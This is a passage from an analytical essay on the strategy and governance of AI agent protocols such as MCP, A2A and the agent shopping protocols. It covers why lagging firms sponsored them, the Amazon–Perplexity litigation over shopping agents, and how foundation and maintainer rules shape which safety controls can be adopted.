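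A leading firm's security objection is therefore more believable when the firm accepts the same limits on its own products and offers a narrower safeguard instead of refusing, and less believable when refusing leaves its own customers less safe. Google's defence of the anti-fragmentation agreements had a similar weakness, since a trademark rule would have protected Android's reputation without keeping Fire OS off other makers' phones.

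### The predictions on phones

Android fits the prediction about the sponsor's position better than Kubernetes or the browsers do. Google had no share of the layer it opened and earned its money in search, an adjacent market. Google's position in RCS also fits, although what it earns from messaging is less clear. Symbian is an exception, because Nokia led when it opened the code.

The prediction that the leader joins late fits this case less well. Nokia never joined the Open Handset Alliance, and Apple has kept its own operating system and still earns a great deal from it. Apple did adopt RCS late, but there is little sign that RCS was taking its customers. Apple announced the change in November 2023, while the Commission was deciding whether the Digital Markets Act should cover iMessage. The Commission decided that it should not, but the threat of regulation may have influenced Apple more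 than competition did.

The theory does best on control points. Google kept control of the Android name, the compatibility tests, the app store and the programming interfaces, and tightened that control as Android grew. It gave up much more control over Kubernetes, probably because Red Hat and the other companies had alternatives. Phone makers outside China, by contrast, could hardly do without Google's app store by 2011.

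The security record is mixed. RCS provides the kind of evidence the theory needs, because the GSMA published the Universal Profile without encryption when the risk was already well known. Android is harder to classify. It scoped permissions from the start, which counts against Anderson's account, but the system required almost no work from developers and relied on users to check a list that few of them read. The version that required some work from developers came in 2015, when Android ran on about four in five of the smartphones sold.

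## Who sponsored the agent protocols, and whether they were behind

No sponsor of an agent protocol had a position in the market for agents comparable to Google's app store, and that market barely existed when the first protocol came out. Whether these sponsors were lagging firms depends on which layer each standard opened, meaning what it made easier for customers to switch. MCP opens AI applications, since a connector written for one also works in another. A2A opens the platforms on which companies build and run their agents. The shopping protocols open the place where a purchase begins, which may be a shop's website, a search engine or an assistant.

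| Protocol | Launched | Sponsor | Sponsor's position then | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | November 2024 | Anthropic | Second in models for businesses, tiny in consumer assistants, no cloud of its own | Claude models |
| Agent Communication Protocol | March 2025 | IBM | Minor in models and cloud | Consulting and business software |
| AGNTCY | March 2025 | Cisco, with several startups | Outside all three markets | Network equipment and security software |
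| A2A | April 2025 | Google | Third in cloud and in models for businesses, small in assistants | Cloud computing |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | September 2025 | Google | First in search, not a large shop | Advertising and cloud computing |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | September 2025 | OpenAI, with the payment company Stripe | First in assistants, new to shopping | ChatGPT; for Stripe, payment processing |
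| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | January 2026 | Google | As for AP2 | Advertising |

### Anthropic at the launch of MCP

Anthropic trailed in two markets when it released MCP, by very different margins. Its share of the consumer assistant market was tiny. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimates that Claude received barely 2 percent of visits to AI assistants' websites in June 2025, while ChatGPT received about 76 percent. Those figures leave out phone apps and date from seven months after MCP's launch, but they suggest how far behind Claude was.

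The gap was much smaller in models sold to businesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an estimate from that same November by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, which gave OpenAI 34 percent of this market and Anthropic 24 percent, up from 12. Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). An independent count by Ramp, which issues corporate cards to roughly 50,000 American companies and can see which of them pay for AI products, is less favorable to Anthropic. Only one in 25 paid Anthropic in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026).

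The complement here is access to models, which Anthropic sells. A model is worth more when it can reach a company's files and software. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, made roughly this point when OpenAI adopted the protocol, writing in a post quoted by TechRepublic that models are most useful when they connect to "the data you already have and software you already use". Four of the six early adopters that Anthropic named at the launch (Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph) made tools for programmers, the customers with whom Claude was doing best. If MCP made those tools better, their makers would probably buy more of whichever model they used, which was often Claude.

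Every model maker gains from cheap connectors, so that alone doesn't explain why a small one wrote the standard. Suppose a maker of accounting software can build a connector for $3,000, and each percentage point of assistant users it reaches brings in $100 a month. A connector that works only with ChatGPT, which has 76 percent of users, pays for itself in 12 days. One that works only with Claude, which has 2 percent, takes 15 months, so few companies would build it. If both assistants accept the same connector, Claude can use everything developers build for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT gains almost nothing. On these numbers, the laggard has a much stronger reason to pay for a common format.

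### OpenAI joins within four months

OpenAI announced on 26 March 2025 that it would support MCP, first in its toolkit for building agents and then in ChatGPT's desktop app. SiliconANGLE considered this notable because the protocol came from Anthropic, OpenAI's best-funded startup rival (*OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Microsoft had already announced its support.

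OpenAI's adoption of MCP fits the theory badly. A leader should hold out until the standard starts to hurt it, as Amazon did for three years before joining the Kubernetes foundation. OpenAI adopted MCP after four months, when about three-quarters of assistant traffic still went to ChatGPT. A likely reason is that it led in users but not in connectors. It had tried its own ways of linking ChatGPT to outside services, beginning with plugins. When it presented its latest attempt to developers in October 2025, Willison, who was in the audience, noticed that it didn't mention the earlier ones. With no large stock of proprietary connectors to protect, OpenAI could offer the ones that other developers had written for MCP to its own users, who by that October numbered more than 800 million a week. As with Microsoft and Windows, more outside software made the leader's product more valuable.

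Adopting MCP doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much either. ChatGPT's share of visits fell to about 53 percent by May 2026, but its total visits held roughly steady while the market grew. Similarweb calculates that Claude's rise accounts for only about 7 of the 23 points ChatGPT lost. Most of the rest went to Gemini, which Google can distribute through its search engine, Android and its office software, so a shared format for connectors probably had little to do with the decline in ChatGPT's share.

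### Anthropic gives the protocol away

Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Bloomberg and Cloudflare among the other top-tier members. Anthropic was in a stronger position than when it launched MCP, but estimates of how much stronger differ. Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), which combined a survey of about 500 American business decision-makers with a model of the market, placed Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI that month, but Ramp's data on its own customers placed Anthropic well behind. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's data the following April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace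 AI adoption* (2026).

| Date | Count | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Menlo (investor in Anthropic), business market for models | 34% | 24% |
| Mid-2025 | Menlo, business market for models | 25% | 32% |
| June 2025 | Similarweb, visits to assistants' websites | 76% | 2% |
| December 2025 | Menlo, business spending on models | 27% | 40% |
| December 2025 | Ramp, companies that pay | 37% | 17% |
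| April 2026 | Ramp, companies that pay | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| May 2026 | Similarweb, visits to assistants' websites | 53% | 9% |

Menlo and Ramp could both be right. Menlo estimates how much businesses spend on access to models, while Ramp counts the companies that pay anything, so a firm with fewer customers who each spend more could lead in Menlo's figures and trail in Ramp's. Ramp's economist also published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's prospects on the day his figures first showed it ahead, so he seems unlikely to have been promoting the company.

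Being behind therefore explains Anthropic's launch of MCP better than its donation. If Menlo is even roughly right, Anthropic gave away a standard that by then made it easier for customers to leave, because a company's connectors keep working when it changes models. A purely strategic sponsor should lose interest at that point. Anthropic could still gain from openness in consumer assistants, where it was far behind. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* puts Claude at 2.2 percent as late as February 2026. But the simpler explanation, that Anthropic wanted connectors to work everywhere because its models need them, covers both the launch and the donation.

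Anthropic did keep its own directory in the Claude apps, which has more than 950 MCP servers and takes submissions from developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) also describes usage dashboards for listed connectors and a way for Claude to reach servers inside a company's private network. Other companies can build the same things for their assistants, so the directory gives Anthropic much less power than the Play Store gives Google. It could matter more if Claude became the assistant most people used.

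### Would rivals have built on Anthropic's standard?

Defenders of these donations usually say that companies won't build on a standard a competitor owns. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's backers, who include direct competitors, stay together only because no single participant controls the protocol. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all supported MCP while Anthropic still owned it, which is evidence against the strong form of this claim.

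A weaker form of the argument fits better. Supporting a rival's protocol is a small commitment if a company can drop it later, and an open licence lets anyone carry on with a copy if the owner misbehaves. Building a product line around the protocol, or paying engineers to improve it, is a bigger commitment, and a company may want a say in the rules first. A2A partly supports this. More than 50 companies backed it at its launch, but Amazon, Google's largest competitor in the cloud, joined around the time that Google handed the project to the Linux Foundation. The argument explains why a sponsor gives up control of a standard, not why it wrote one, so it can be true alongside the theory about lagging firms.

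Google donated Kubernetes thirteen months after releasing it, and Anthropic kept MCP for about as long. Google donated A2A in less than three months. Some developers thought Anthropic had donated MCP too early. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ called MCP barely a year old and turbulent, and contrasted it with Kubernetes, which the commenter said had proved itself before it became the backbone of a foundation. Borg, the predecessor of Kubernetes, had proved itself inside Google, but Kubernetes itself was about as new as MCP when Google donated it. Sponsors may have learned from Kubernetes that donating a project early brings in partners, or they may have had less to lose, since none of these protocols earned money directly.

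### Google, IBM and Cisco

When Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025, it trailed in all three markets that bear on agents. Gemini received about 6 percent of visits to AI assistants that spring, according to Similarweb figures reported in The Decoder. Menlo puts Google's share of business spending on models at 21 percent for 2025, third behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was also third in cloud computing, well behind Amazon and Microsoft. Its cloud division ran the A2A project and sells the machines and tools customers use to build A2A agents.

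The first A2A partners show that Google wanted its agents to work with the software where large companies already keep their data. They included Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Workday and Atlassian, whose products hold customer records, accounts and staff files. Rao Surapaneni, the Google executive in charge, told VentureBeat that each such firm specializes because it owns some of the data, and that customers don't want to keep switching between systems. If Google's agents can work with all of them, a company can choose Google's cloud for its agents without first moving its data there. Surapaneni also presented A2A as complementary to MCP, which Google had just begun to support, and admitted that adoption had not reached a tipping point.

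It is difficult to name a leader that Google was chasing in agents. Menlo estimates that agent platforms, such as those of Salesforce, Writer and Glean, took in only about $750 million in 2025. It also found that only 16 percent of the AI systems in use at large companies were full agents, able to plan, act and adjust to the results. Google trailed in the neighbouring markets, but nobody was far ahead in the layer that A2A opened, which helps to explain why the bigger cloud companies didn't resist. Amazon and Microsoft were among the founding members when Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025 (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). Both now let customers run A2A agents on their clouds and charge for the computing, much as Amazon does with Kubernetes.

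IBM and Cisco started before Google but gave way to it. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did much the same job as A2A, but IBM had a very small share of the cloud market and little presence in AI models, so it could bring few users to its protocol. It merged the protocol into A2A in August 2025, five months after launching it. IBM earns its money from consulting and business software, so it makes little difference to IBM whose protocol becomes the standard, as long as there is one.

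Cisco had organized AGNTCY with four AI startups, LangChain, Galileo, LlamaIndex and Glean. When A2A moved to the Linux Foundation, Cisco joined as a founding member and began adding A2A to AGNTCY's components for finding agents, proving their identity, carrying their messages and monitoring them. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) quotes Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer, calling A2A the "syntactic layer" of communication between agents. Cisco had stopped competing over the message format and started supplying what the format leaves out. Its identity software is worth more if A2A spreads but less if A2A builds in an identity system, so Cisco has mixed reasons for wanting the core protocol to do more.

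### How many people use them

Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, which Anthropic reports as a fourfold increase since the start of the year. The growth is more informative than the total because automated downloads probably inflate both counts.

The usual measure for A2A is the number of organizations that support it, which was more than 50 in April 2025, more than 100 that June and more than 150 in April 2026. Support can mean anything from a product that depends on the protocol to a logo on a launch page. LangChain backed both A2A and AGNTCY in the spring of 2025 and also had its own agent protocol. This was a sensible hedge, but it shows how little such backing commits a company to. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the number of foundation members grew from fewer than 40 to more than 250 in eight months,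 but that measure has the same weakness.

Better evidence comes from China. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its phones, to work with agents inside other companies' apps. Celia can give an app's agent a long task, use it to operate the app, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect. It lets assistants from Huawei and several Android phone makers start messages, voice calls and video calls, under what the foundation calls dual authorization.

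Huawei lost access to Google's apps in 2019 because of American export restrictions, yet it can use A2A, a protocol that Google wrote, without asking Google for anything. Google has clearly given up more control over A2A than over Android. Tencent, whose app WeChat dominates messaging in China, chose to open it to outside assistants, although they could come between WeChat and its users. The features it has opened so far are modest, since somebody who asks Celia to call a friend on WeChat still ends up using WeChat.

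### Protocols for shopping and payment

In September 2025 Google and OpenAI each launched a protocol for purchases by agents. Google works with PayPal on its protocol, AP2, which adds a payment step to A2A. Agents can use A2A to find a product and agree on a price, and AP2 then handles payment authorization. By April 2026 more than 60 organizations, mostly in payments and finance, supported AP2. Google's later protocol, UCP, covers shopping more broadly and can use AP2 to record cryptographic evidence that the user agreed to buy.

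OpenAI and Stripe designed their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy things inside ChatGPT. (IBM's ACP is a different protocol.) OpenAI led in assistants by a wide margin, so it counts as a lagging firm only in shopping, where it trailed Amazon, the world's largest online marketplace. Google had a similar problem, because shoppers who start on Amazon see no Google ads. A protocol that lets an assistant buy from any shop helps both companies by giving shoppers less reason to start on Amazon. Stripe and PayPal earn fees on payments, so they gain wherever the purchase begins.

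The plan has gone less smoothly than the one for connectors. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes Instant Checkout as being revamped, and speculates that a new OpenAI-Amazon partnership could turn it into an Amazon buy button. If that happened, Amazon, the leader in shopping, would have reached OpenAI, the leader in assistants, through a private deal, and smaller shops would gain little.

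### Amazon and outside agents

Amazon has been much less open to other companies' AI in its online store than in its cloud business. In November 2025 it blocked several of OpenAI's web crawlers, including the one ChatGPT uses to look up live information. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI shopping, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the internet's front door, not its back end.

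Suppose Amazon earns $4 on each kettle it sells, plus $2 from sellers who advertise on the page, and 100 customers want an agent to buy a kettle for them. If Amazon admits the agent, and the agent buys every kettle there but ignores the advertisements, Amazon earns $400. If Amazon blocks the agent and all the customers stay, it earns $600, so blocking is more profitable unless more than a third of them leave. If the agent also compares prices and places a quarter of the orders with other shops, Amazon earns only $300 by admitting it, and blocking is more profitable until half the customers leave. A small shop with few visitors and no advertising business has much less to lose by admitting agents, and may gain customers it would never have reached.

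Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when an agent was doing the shopping (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). A federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop on 9 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order eight days later. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). While the judges were considering the case, Amazon added its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to its search bar.

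The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the case depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers, the act that the federal anti-hacking law covers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the user's machine to carry out. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's software as a tool. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The ruling covers only anti-hacking law and an early stage of the case, and the judges noted that a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly, might be treated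 differently.

The court left this ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On the evening of 20 September, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

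Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is fair if an agent is another business between the shop and its customer. It is less apt if the agent is the customer's own tool, like a browser, because a restaurant doesn't choose which car its diners arrive in. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet as the customer's tool for the purposes of one law. Contract law may give a different answer, since customers who open an Amazon account accept conditions that forbid unauthorized agents.

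Some of Amazon's complaints are about safety. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. Another complaint, that agents bypass Amazon's personalized pages, is commercial. As with Apple's objections, it is useful to ask whether the leader offers a narrower safeguard instead of refusing. Amazon asks agents to operate openly, which is reasonable and which a protocol could provide. But it also claims the right to turn away an agent that does identify itself. Complying therefore makes an agent easier to block, which gives its maker a good commercial reason not to comply.

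## Who decides what goes into the agent protocols

A protocol that required every agent to identify itself would address part of Amazon's complaint about Muse, but someone has to write that requirement and others have to accept it. MCP and A2A each have their own maintainers, who decide what the specification contains and can add or drop a login rule without asking the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The foundation decides how to spend its members' money, who may join and which projects it hosts.

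### What foundation members pay for

All eight of the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum memberships, priced at $350,000 each, are taken. Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American companies, took them at the founding (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Each Platinum member gets a seat on the Governing Board and, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), a seat on the Technical Committee. Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon.

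Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared board seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify took in January 2026. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on headcount. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates but cannot vote. The foundation had 305 members by 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so about one in 38 has a guaranteed say on the board.

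When the foundation launched, Melvin Carvalho complained on a W3C mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, and that the money mostly pays their staff. Both points are fair, but the fee buys less than Carvalho feared. The foundation can host a new project only if more than half of the Technical Committee (at least five of its eight members) vote for it and the board then approves. It now hosts ten projects, including MCP, A2A and several tools for running agents. Hosting gives a project staff support and a neutral reputation, which can help one protocol beat another, but it doesn't let the foundation's members edit the protocol's text.

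The foundation also has seven working groups. Three of them, on identity and trust, on security and privacy, and on observability and traceability, cover roughly the same matters as the three controls. Their job is to send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. Neither body writes MCP or A2A, so a working group that wanted a compulsory audit record would still have to persuade the protocols' maintainers.

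### MCP's eight votes

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, individuals hold the seats, not companies. Maintainers look after parts of the project, such as the software kits, and Core Maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Two of the Core Maintainers are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. The project calls this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old open-source joke. Under its rules on contributor roles, Lead Maintainers do serve for life.

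The governance rules list the eight names without their employers, but announcements from 2026 give them. Model Context Protocol named Delimarsky's and Liguori's employers when it promoted the two, and its *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* named the employers of three newcomers, Alexander, McCaffrey and Van Gent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies Soria Parra's and Cooper's employers, and the Linux Foundation's *MCP Dev Summit North America* identifies Carleton's.

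| Core Maintainer | Employer | Lead Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Anthropic | Yes |
| Den Delimarsky | Anthropic | Yes |
| Peter Alexander | Anthropic | No |
| Paul Carleton | Anthropic | No |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Microsoft | No |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Google | No |
| Clare Liguori | Amazon | No |
| Nick Cooper | OpenAI | No |

All five employers are Platinum members of the foundation, and Cooper also sits on its board, so the two groups overlap despite their formal separation.

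Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it. Four of the eight Core Maintainers work at Anthropic and four at other companies, so the six votes needed must include at least two from each group. None of the four from other companies can propose a change. LF Projects, a legal entity of the Linux Foundation, must also approve any change.

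The two Lead Maintainers could also change who votes. Appointing four more colleagues from Anthropic would give the company eight of twelve votes, or two-thirds. Removing two of the outsiders would also give it two-thirds, with four of six. Nothing suggests that they are considering this. New Core Maintainers normally need six months' standing as a Maintainer, LF Projects could refuse the amendment, and such an obvious attempt to take control would probably drive the other companies away. But the two-thirds rule is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it is meant to check the Lead Maintainers and yet relies on their restraint.

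Some of the project's lower-level rules guard against one employer dominating. For example, a Core Maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't share an employer with either side. No comparable rule limits how many Core Maintainers may work for one company, although the Kubernetes steering committee has such a limit. Maintainers also keep their seats when they change employers. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before he joined Anthropic, and a Core Maintainer who made the same move today would shift the balance between companies without a vote.

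Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, proposed the amendment rule on 5 December 2025, four days before the foundation's launch, and also sponsored the proposal. He considered letting any maintainer propose amendments, but thought this could make the project unstable. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive and chose five days. These are ordinary reasons, and a project with no succession plan would have been worse off. Still, MCP entered neutral governance with its founders already holding the power to change its rules. In April 2026, maintainers reassured a conference that little had changed in how they ran the project since the move, according to Newcomer (2026), in *MCP maintainers from Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, and OpenAI lay out enterprise security*.

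### Merit and the power to refuse

Manik Surtani, now the foundation's chief technology officer, defends arrangements like this one as merit-based. He told HackerNoon that technical decisions go to active participants in each project, whichever company employs them. Anthropic's engineers wrote the first version of MCP and know it well. Delimarsky co-wrote the authorization specification and introduced the rule that a client must name the server it wants a token for. A committee with one seat per company might have chosen someone who knew less about security.

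Merit is a good reason for these people to have seats, but a weaker reason for two of them to have a lifetime veto. Merit also partly reflects money, because a company that pays engineers to work on a protocol full time will produce most of the people who have earned a seat.

Rivals have a better defence in their ability to refuse to implement what they don't like. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make many of the applications that use MCP. If Anthropic pushed through a change that suited only Claude, they could ignore it, or copy the specification under its open licence and develop it without Anthropic. The four browser makers beat the W3C in 2018 by declining to implement its text. This threat probably restrains the Lead Maintainers more than any clause in the rules.

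Both powers make it easier to block a control than to add one. Suppose six of the eight Core Maintainers wanted MCP to require an audit record for every payment. One Lead Maintainer who thought the requirement too burdensome could veto it. If both Lead Maintainers supported it but the makers of the largest applications refused to build it, the rule would have little practical effect. A burdensome control therefore needs nearly everyone's agreement. A company that wants stronger protection can add it to its own product, but it can't make other companies do the same.

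Other accounts of the foundation are more favourable. Nalley credits it with enabling MCP Apps, a joint OpenAI and Anthropic project that lets tools show interactive screens inside a chat. This claim is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' assurance that little had changed, and OpenAI had already supported MCP for nearly nine months before the donation. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that interoperability depends on lasting processes for changing and testing a protocol as well as on message formats, and that a neutral body took charge unusually early. Most of them work for Microsoft, which has a Platinum seat and a Core Maintainer, but they have a point about process.

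### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

Anyone who wants to make a substantial change to MCP must write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which describes the change and the reasons for it. When the project introduced SEPs in July 2025, it invited people to open one as an issue on GitHub, where the project keeps its files, and look for a maintainer to sponsor it, but the current rules include more requirements.

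A consumer group that wanted every host to ask the user before an agent pays anyone would follow the steps in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

1. The group checks the project's roadmap. A proposal outside the priority areas waits longer and has to meet a higher standard.
2. It takes the idea to the MCP working group responsible for that area, a different body from the foundation's working groups, and wins its consensus. If no such group exists, it has to help start one.
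3. It writes the proposal, including the security implications, and builds a working prototype. A design document without code isn't enough.
4. The working group agrees to sponsor the proposal and names a person to manage it. A proposal without a sponsor after 180 days goes dormant.
5. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept it, reject it or return it with comments. They look for community support and a good fit with the roadmap, among other things.
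6. After acceptance, the author supplies the specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test. A separate file has to match every MUST and SHOULD to a check, or give a documented reason for leaving it out.

Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves without a working group's approval, though the guidelines treat this as exceptional.

None of this requires a fee. But if the consumer group hired an engineer at $150,000 a year and she spent a third of her time on the proposal for nine months, her work on it would cost the group $37,500, with no guarantee of success. The payment and software companies that would have to add the confirmation screen already employ such engineers and attend the meetings.

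The demand for tests usefully discourages requirements that sound strict but that no one can check. It may also favour controls that are easier to test. A test can easily confirm that a server rejects a token meant for another server, but it is much harder to confirm that an application showed a person a clear question and waited for an answer, because much of that happens on a screen and not in the messages that MCP defines.

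### Extensions and deprecation

The guidelines also advise authors to try an idea as an extension first, if it can work as one. An extension's name includes a web address written backwards, so two companies can't easily pick the same name, and client and server exchange lists of the extensions they support, as MCP.Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains. They use only the extensions on both lists. An accepted SEP moves an official extension into beta, and a later one makes it stable. Enterprise Managed Authorization became stable in June 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among those adopting it.

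This advice means that many new safety controls will probably start as optional. That is often sensible, because a mistake in an extension affects only those who adopted it, while a mistake in the core affects everyone and is hard to undo. A payment company can also refuse clients that lack an extension it considers essential. Optional controls become a problem when the companies that most need them don't adopt them.

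Removing a feature from the core requires a SEP. Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation* also requires at least twelve months between the release that deprecates a feature and the first release that may remove it. MCP deprecated its Logging feature in July 2026, so the feature will stay until at least 28 July 2027. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove it, but they don't have to.

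The project had reason to want such a rule, because it had added request batching in March 2025 and removed it twelve weeks later. But large companies complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". A year gives developers time for two release cycles without committing the project to permanent support.

The wait can drop to ninety days if either attackers are exploiting a flaw in the feature or a published security advisory describes one, and if the flaw cannot be fixed without removing the feature. Lead Maintainers can veto this too. Ninety days is a long time to leave a dangerous feature in a specification, though a company can switch it off sooner.

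The policy hasn't prevented all abrupt changes. Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, notes that the July 2026 release deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first. The policy helps safety controls in one way, by covering required behaviour as well as messages, so the maintainers would have to give a year's notice before dropping a MUST from the core. It is less clear whether they could soften a MUST to a SHOULD sooner.

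### A2A's eight companies

Agent2Agent (A2A) divides power more evenly. As of March 2026, its governance file gives Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM one seat each on a Technical Steering Committee. Each company chooses its own representative and can replace them. Nobody has a veto, and Google, which wrote the protocol, has one vote out of eight.

Four members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can settle a matter at a thinly attended meeting. A vote held electronically needs five. Under Agent2Agent's *Extension and binding governance*, the same simple majority at a meeting can make an extension official if the extension has a production-quality implementation, some evidence of interest and people committed to maintaining it.

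These eight seats were meant for the start of the project. According to the file, the committee should choose a permanent arrangement, to take effect 18 months after the project began or at another time it chooses. Eighteen months from the Linux Foundation's launch announcement is 23 December 2026. If the committee moves to elections, companies that build on A2A could replace some of the founders.

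In August 2026 A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the AAIF, also part of the Linux Foundation. A2A joined MCP there, and the AAIF's board took over matters of budget and strategy. There is little sign that the move changed who writes A2A's text, and Techzine describes the Linux Foundation's role as legal and operational support. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies "want the whole stack to be open", meaning every layer of software that agents use.

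The move did slightly change which companies have influence around A2A. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have permanent seats on the foundation's board, while Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow are Gold members and share one elected seat. All eight are equal on A2A's own committee. Techzine reports that Google compares its approach to Android, which is an odd comparison given the contracts that came with the Play Store.

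Seats are less widely spread on the technical council of Google's shopping protocol, UCP. Google and Shopify hold four each, and those eight members elect the other four.

### Why committees are slow, and how sponsors choose them

A committee of competing companies can take a long time to agree. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a business (*Standard Setting Committees*, 2012). He compared proposals meant to become standards with documents the IETF publishes only for information, without endorsement. Companies have much more reason to fight over a standard, which might favour a rival's technology, than over a document that binds no one. As more participants came from companies, the standards slowed down relative to the informational documents. Both kinds went through the same organization in the same years,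 so a general increase in workload or complexity can't easily explain the difference.

MCP's Lead Maintainers partly solve this problem because they can break a deadlock that would hold up a committee of equals for months. The project has released five versions of the specification since November 2024. This arrangement gives the other companies less say. Simcoe's result also suggests that companies will take longest to agree on controls that shift costs between them, such as a rule about who must keep a record of a refund, and that they will be tempted to end the argument by making the control an extension, because no one has to accept it.

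Sponsors can also choose which organization to seek approval from. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a sponsor that wants an organization's approval because buyers can't judge a technology for themselves. A strict organization's approval is more convincing, but a friendly one lets the sponsor keep more of what it wants. The sponsor picks the friendliest organization whose approval will still convince buyers.

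Suppose a protocol costs a bank $5 per customer to adopt and will be worth either $10 or $2. A friendly standards organization approves everything, so the bank learns nothing from its approval, while a strict one approves only protocols worth $10. If the bank already thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the protocol is worth $10, it expects a value of $6.80 and will adopt with just the friendly organization's approval. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, it expects $4.40, less than the cost, and the sponsor needs the strict organization's approval. A sponsor can therefore use a friendly organization if its technology is popular, but has to make concessions if the technology is doubtful. A later study by Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao (2007) compared the rules of standards organizations and found that the more sponsor-friendly ones asked sponsors for fewer concessions.

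The two agent protocols fit this pattern fairly well. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted MCP before Anthropic donated it, so Anthropic could hand over the project while its engineers kept the veto. When Google accepted one vote among eight on A2A, the protocol was less than three months old and had many partners but little proven use, though Google may simply have preferred to share control.

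### How a weaker version of TLS found a home

Forum shopping can undo a safety decision. In 2018 the IETF finished TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's main encryption protocol. It dropped an old method in which a server's long-term key protected every connection, so a thief who recorded the traffic and later stole the key could read all of it. TLS 1.3 provides forward secrecy, which means that each connection uses a fresh key that both sides then discard, so stealing the long-term key later doesn't let anyone decrypt old traffic.

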